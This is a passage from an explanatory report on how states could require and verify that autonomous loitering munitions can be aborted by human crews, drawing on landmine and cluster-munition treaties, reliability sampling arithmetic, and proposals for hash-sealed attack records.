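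GAO cautioned that its ten cases can't show how common any of this is. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The survey predates the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which prioritized speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On September 21, three Democratic senators wrote that the Pentagon may have put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

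The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither as of October 22.

### What the Senate's bill would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put both duties into law. It would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase the directive already uses. It would also require systems to allow supervision by human operators and include methods for intervention or termination, with fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control.

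The bill is stricter in one respect than the directive, whose only requirement that operators be able to intervene is in its definition of a supervised weapon. The homing missile with a flight timer and no receiver would probably have difficulty meeting a requirement for supervision or manual control, unless choosing the target before launch counts as supervision. That would depend largely on the bill's definitions and which weapons it covers.

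The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. If it copied the two checklists unchanged, the gap between them would remain, though the separate requirement to include a method of termination would make it less serious. The association gives no figures for the speed or reliability of any feature it lists.

Two other provisions would help investigators by requiring systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon to track failures, unintended behavior and near misses in an incident repository. If a munition pulled out of its dive one second before hitting a van, the repository would include the near miss, and testers on the next program could use it to choose a cutoff.

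The committee behind the draft supports autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its Republican majority accepted language drawn largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which suggests that a duty to include a means of stopping need not be a partisan matter. The draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, and negotiators often drop provisions before then. The rewrite of the directive that Trump ordered in June needs no vote in Congress and could also remove the termination clause from the development checklist.

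## What another state could check

In the Pentagon's process, the government that owns the weapon does all the checking. Another government might want to find out for itself whether a munition can break off an attack, for example before it accepts limits on its own similar weapons. States have some experience with a simpler version of this problem, because since 1907 treaties have required certain weapons to become harmless.

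### Treaties that make weapons harmless

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, published by the U.S. State Department, covers torpedoes and naval mines that explode on contact. The CCW's protocol on landmines took its present form in the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996). The ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans most weapons that scatter small bombs, but its definition leaves out some that have safety features.

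| Treaty | Weapon | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Unanchored contact mine | Harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it ceases to control it |
| 1907 | Anchored contact mine | Harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| 1907 | Torpedo | Harmless when it has missed |
| 1996 | Anti-personnel mine scattered from a distance | At most 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days; with a back-up, at most one in 1,000 works as a mine after 120 days |
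| 1996 | Anti-vehicle mine scattered from a distance | "To the extent feasible", an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, and a back-up |
| 2008 | Submunition in an exempt weapon | An electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature |

Like a lost-link rule, the rule on drifting mines takes effect when people lose control of the weapon. It sets a deadline in minutes, which neither the American directive nor the December 2025 Geneva draft does for any weapon. Another navy would still have struggled to enforce it. Sailors could establish that a drifting mine was live, but only the crew that laid it knew when they had lost control of it. The convention has no inspection clause and applies only if every belligerent has joined. According to the abstract of *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, the convention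 has never strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

The 1996 limits on anti-personnel mines are more exact, and they combine two mechanisms. Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate. Up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct, but only 10 may still work on day 120. The back-up, usually a battery that runs down, therefore has to disable 990 of the 1,000, or 99 percent. If *f* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least this share of them:

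1 − 0.001 / *f*

| Mines that fail to self-destruct | Share of these that the back-up must disable |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.1 percent | None, though the protocol still requires a back-up |

The calculation assumes that no mine self-destructs late, between day 30 and day 120. Late explosions would leave the back-up with less to do.

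The same protocol is much looser about anti-vehicle mines. It gives no figures for them, and a back-up must stop each mine from working once the mine "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army laid it. Only that army knows the purpose, so this limit has the same weakness as one that depends on a commander's intentions.

The weapons exempted by the cluster munitions treaty are the closest comparison to loitering munitions. An exempt weapon contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms and be able to detect and engage a single target. An inspector could count the submunitions, weigh them and open one to look for the electronics. But the treaty also requires a self-destruction mechanism without specifying how often it must work. A government could argue that a mechanism that fails one time in three qualifies, although a critic could answer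 that the exemption is meant for weapons that avoid the risks of unexploded submunitions.

### Why mines can be sampled

A mine's self-destruction mechanism is essentially a timer, and it stays the same from the factory to the minefield. Anyone with access to the mines can take some at random from a production lot, arm them, wait thirty days and count how many are left. The protocol requires new mines to carry their country of origin, month and year of production, and a serial or lot number, so testers can tell which lot they are sampling.

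At 95 percent confidence, the formula for the munition's abort trials would require 29 mines without a failure to support the 90 percent standard, and 2,995 to support the one-in-1,000 standard. Leaving 2,995 mines in a fenced field for four months is practical, unlike flying as many test dives. The trial needs no crew or jammer, and the result shouldn't depend much on who runs it.

The United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for a CCW expert group, explains why mines have the second mechanism. Self-destruction is an active process, so if it fails, the mine remains lethal. Every battery eventually runs down, and a mine that can't work without one then becomes safe. The munition's abort function is also an active process, and if it fails, the dive continues. No component makes the munition safe by failing, since a dead battery only stops the steering.

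The American paper also shows the limits of trusting an owner's own figures. It reports tests of 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines, none of them live after 15 days, which supports a reliability of about 99.995 percent. But it also describes the self-destruction mechanism as 99.9999 percent reliable, and showing that by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure. On a later question-and-answer page, the U.S. Department of Defense puts the chance that an American mine is still active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. The department may have reached this figure by multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms, which assumes that they fail independently.

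Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (2004) on American landmine policy disputes the claims. In 2002, the year of the paper, the Pentagon gave congressional auditors test records showing reliability problems with eight of its self-destructing mine systems, including mines that did not self-destruct. Both accounts could be true if the mines that failed to explode were already inert, which someone with independent access to the mines could check.

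Even the exact figures can be disputed. The United States used 165,030 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and clearance teams later found about 1 percent of them, or roughly 1,650. The American paper says these were harmless because they had broken on landing and never activated. The protocol counts only activated mines, so if that is right, they weren't failures under its rules. Human Rights Watch replies that deminers have to treat every mine they find as live, whatever its timer did.

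### Precise rules without inspectors

The 1996 protocol does not let anyone inspect another state's mines. Its members meet every year, report on matters including the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and agree to consult one another about problems. Each government must prevent and suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction. A state could declare that it would delay applying the self-destruction rules to its older mines for up to nine years.

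Several participants regretted the lack of inspections. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, called it disappointing that states had accepted binding obligations but could not agree on independent verification, according to the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996). The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996) records that the American delegate listed a mechanism for investigating compliance among the provisions that his government had favored and the protocol lacked. A U.S. Senate report also lists an "effective mechanism to verify compliance" among the American aims for the talks.

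A rule is precise if people can agree on what would breach it, even if no outsider can check for breaches. The anti-personnel mine limits are precise but unverified. A verifiable but imprecise rule would be almost useless, because an inspector with full access to a munition still couldn't report a breach of "in a timely manner" until states had agreed on what "timely" means.

A precise rule can be useful even without inspections. Suppose deminers search a field where an army scattered 10,000 anti-personnel mines five months earlier and find 60 that still work. The protocol requires the army to record how many mines it laid and when, and to share those records after the fighting if it no longer holds the area. The limit would allow about ten live mines, and chance might explain twelve or thirteen, but not 60. The evidence is much weaker when a munition hits a delivery van. The wreckage shows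 what was hit, but not when the van arrived or whether the munition's operators tried to abort.

The cluster munitions treaty goes slightly further than the mines protocol. If one member doubts another's compliance, it can send a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can take the matter to the next meeting of members. The treaty also requires annual reports with color photographs and technical details such as fuses, but only for cluster munitions. Its definition of cluster munitions excludes weapons with certain safety features, so the reports seem to leave those weapons out.

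### What an inspector could learn

Watching how an autonomous munition behaves is the least intrusive way to check it. If an army jams the frequencies around its radar and the munitions keep diving, it has evidence about the rule they follow when they lose contact with their crew. That evidence can mislead, because the crew may have approved the attack before the jamming began, or the crew's radio may have switched to a frequency that still worked. A munition that pulls up may have received an abort command, reached a time limit or lost the radar's signal.

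*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) suggests two outward signs that people are not controlling a weapon: it reacts faster than a person could, or a swarm splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly handle. The second sign also matters for termination, because operators can't stop every attack if they can't follow every group. Neither sign shows whether the abort function works.

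Inspectors who may open a munition and find no radio receiver know that nobody can call it back, but finding a receiver does not prove that someone can, because the software may ignore abort commands. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, similarly points out that the same vehicle can attack under remote control or under its own computer's control, and that only the software differs. He would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see bomb bays and attachment points under the wings, but he thinks it is too late for that.

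To demonstrate the whole system, the host could stage the abort trial with the mock radar and the van for the inspectors. But three successful aborts in three demonstrations support a reliability of only about 37 percent, and the host would choose the munition, the weather and the crew. The inspectors could ask to pick munitions at random from a depot, decide when the van arrives and bring their own jammer. Even a host whose abort function works might refuse, because the trial would reveal how much jamming the radio can withstand.

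Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Altmann concluded that access to the software can't settle a similar question, whether a remotely controlled weapon has a hidden option to attack by itself. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, they judged it "virtually impossible" for inspectors to confirm that no such option exists and thought that governments would find the attempt far too intrusive.

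Inspectors can confirm that a termination function exists by watching it work. But a state that wants assurance that the crew can *always* stop a dive also needs to know that the software has no mode that ignores the abort command, which again raises the harder problem of proving that something is absent.

Software updates cause trouble for all of these methods. Suppose inspectors read the code and watch 29 successful aborts, and the next day the army loads a version that ignores abort commands in the last fifteen seconds of a dive, perhaps because an enemy has been sending false ones. The inspection report, though accurate when written, no longer applies. Altmann expects the same problem with autonomy, because after the inspectors leave, an owner could quickly upload a version that attacks by itself. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software and compare it on their next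 visit. That would reveal that the software had changed but not how, and an army at war changes its software constantly.

Gubrud and Altmann are somewhat reassured by the scale of weapons programs, because militarily useful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide. That argument is weaker for termination, because disabling an abort command is a much smaller job than developing a weapon that can find targets.

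A flight timer that shuts a munition down would be almost as easy to check as a mine if the developer put it on a separate circuit board that software updates can't reach. Inspectors could draw 29 munitions at random, start their timers and see whether each munition shuts down. Tags on the boards would show whether anyone had replaced a board since the last visit. But the timer would not help the driver of the van. An abort command might, though it depends on a radio link, the software and a crew, all of which can change after an inspection.

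### Sealing the record of an attack

Because advance checks are weak, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterward. They wanted a treaty requiring a person to select each target and decide to attack it, and an international organization that could investigate suspicious cases. The investigators would need attack records that a government couldn't secretly alter later.

Under the scheme, the operator's console would record the video and other data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The record would also identify the operator and the commander, perhaps through physical keys that each must keep and that the weapon wouldn't work without. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a device with open hardware and software, would compute a hash of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody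 can reconstruct the record from the hash.

The glass box would store the hash with the time of the attack command. A second box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the console's hash over the radio link. If the second box holds the hash and the hash's time is earlier than the firing, the weapon was in contact with that console when it attacked. The international organization would collect the hashes during inspections. Months later, it could pick an attack, at random or because of an allegation, ask the state for the full record and compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

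Under this scheme, checking a random sample of records can reveal failed aborts. Suppose an army carries out 200 attacks, and the crew's abort command fails in 10 of them. If the organization draws 30 records at random, it has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one of the failures.

But the scheme was built to show that a person *started* each attack. The 2013 record ends with the command to engage, and Altmann's 2024 version stops shortly after it. In the van case, the relevant events come later: the van arrives, the crew sends the abort command, the munition receives it and the turn begins. The record would have to run until impact. That isn't difficult for a drone that fires a missile and flies home, but a loitering munition destroys its own recorder. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the console before it attacks. The record would then lack the last seconds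 and, if the enemy is jamming, everything after the link failed. The console data could prove that the crew had pressed the button, but the record of the munition's response would be lost.

A matching code also doesn't prove that a record was true when the state sealed it. An army could feed staged video into the console. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove who gave a command, and Altmann wants systematic research on cheating. When he wrote, the scheme had not been tried even in simulation, and rules for weapons that destroy themselves still had to be worked out. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

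The 2013 paper has one provision specifically about stopping. It would permit certain automatic defenses against incoming missiles and shells, where people are too slow to decide, but would require them to give the operator, as far as feasible, adequate information and the most time and opportunity to abort. This is stricter than the American definition of a supervised weapon, but neither gives figures.

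In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combine sealed records with routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, and with each state's own intelligence. They believe this would make cheating not worth the risk. That is plausible for a large secret program of autonomous weapons, but an army that secretly disabled the abort function on a few hundred munitions would be much less likely to be caught.

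### Why a state might refuse

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off in any agreement with monitoring. The more access inspectors have, the more they may learn about a state's weaknesses, and the harm to its security can outweigh the benefit of the deal. This trade-off is especially awkward for termination functions. To judge the munition's abort function properly, an inspector needs figures that would also help an enemy, such as how late in the dive it works and how much jamming defeats it. Sealed records reduce this problem because the organization holds only codes until the state hands over a record. The proposal for sealed records would also let the state disclose just the relevant details.

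Altmann recalls that in past debates governments sometimes called an agreement unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. One way to tell whether the claim is sincere is to see whether the government supports research on verification. An American commission on AI, which Altmann quotes, passed that test because it recommended looking for technical means to verify future agreements, even though it called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

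Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, under which verification is effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification could fail this test badly if an update made thousands of munitions ignore a lost link, because the violation might first appear on the first day of a war. But Nitze's standard suits treaties that limit military strength. A rule that protects van drivers can also work through investigations and punishment after the event, for which a record that arrives months later is still useful.

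A rule's prospects also depend on what armies would give up by following it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and feasibility covers the social and political factors that help or hinder an agreement. By this measure, the self-destructing mine was an easy case. The American paper of 2002 praised it because friendly troops could soon cross ground they had mined, and estimated the extra cost at under 20 dollars per mine. An abort command also has military value, since a crew may need to save its own troops from a munition. A rule requiring munitions to break off whenever the link fails would give a large advantage to anyone with a jammer, so armies would have a strong motive to cheat.

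Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the features of AI that make it hard to control. One difficulty, which they also discuss in the introduction to their 2022 report, is that AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, unlike a landmine or a missile. This objection has less force against a termination rule than against a ban on military AI, because states can require a munition to obey an abort command without restricting image-recognition software. According to CNAS (2022), Scharre and Lamberth argue in the report that steps taken now could shape the technology and make it more controllable in the long run. For munitions, that might mean agreeing, before armies buy a weapon in the thousands, on what it should log.

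Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of international agreements on AI can depend on whether they can be verified. The 1996 mines protocol is a partial counterexample, because states accepted exact figures without any inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point to others, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though the bans have no compliance measures. However, most armies can do without these weapons.

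### Exchanging reviews instead

States could also compare how they review their own weapons without opening the weapons to inspection. The Geneva draft of December 2025 encourages such exchanges for legal reviews. These exchanges cost little, need no new organization, and can begin before governments agree on a treaty. They are better suited to catching mistakes than cheating, and much of the risk to the van comes from mistakes, such as a test plan that never includes an attempt to stop the munition.

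States could ask each other questions that disclose little. A government could state, without revealing any figures, whether each type of munition can be aborted after launch, whether its testers tried the abort under jamming, whether somebody outside the program approved the latest moment at which the abort must work, and whether the testers repeat the trials after an update. The answers would help other governments notice gaps in their own reviews, and a false answer would be embarrassing if wreckage or a witness later contradicted it. The annual reports under the mines protocol could serve as a model, since they already cover the steps that states take to meet technical requirements.

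The weakness is that the owner writes the answers, so a government that intended to disable its abort functions could still submit a convincing description of its review process. Altmann suggests a modest improvement that wouldn't need a treaty either, in which a trusted intermediary could hold the codes for sealed attack records and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A government accused of hitting the van on purpose might welcome this, because it could show that its crew had pressed the abort button.

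A state that buys the munition can test the seller's claims itself by sending 29 of the munitions against a mock radar, using its own van and jammer. The results would cover only the export version with the software installed that day, so the buyer's army would have to repeat the trials whenever the seller sent an update.
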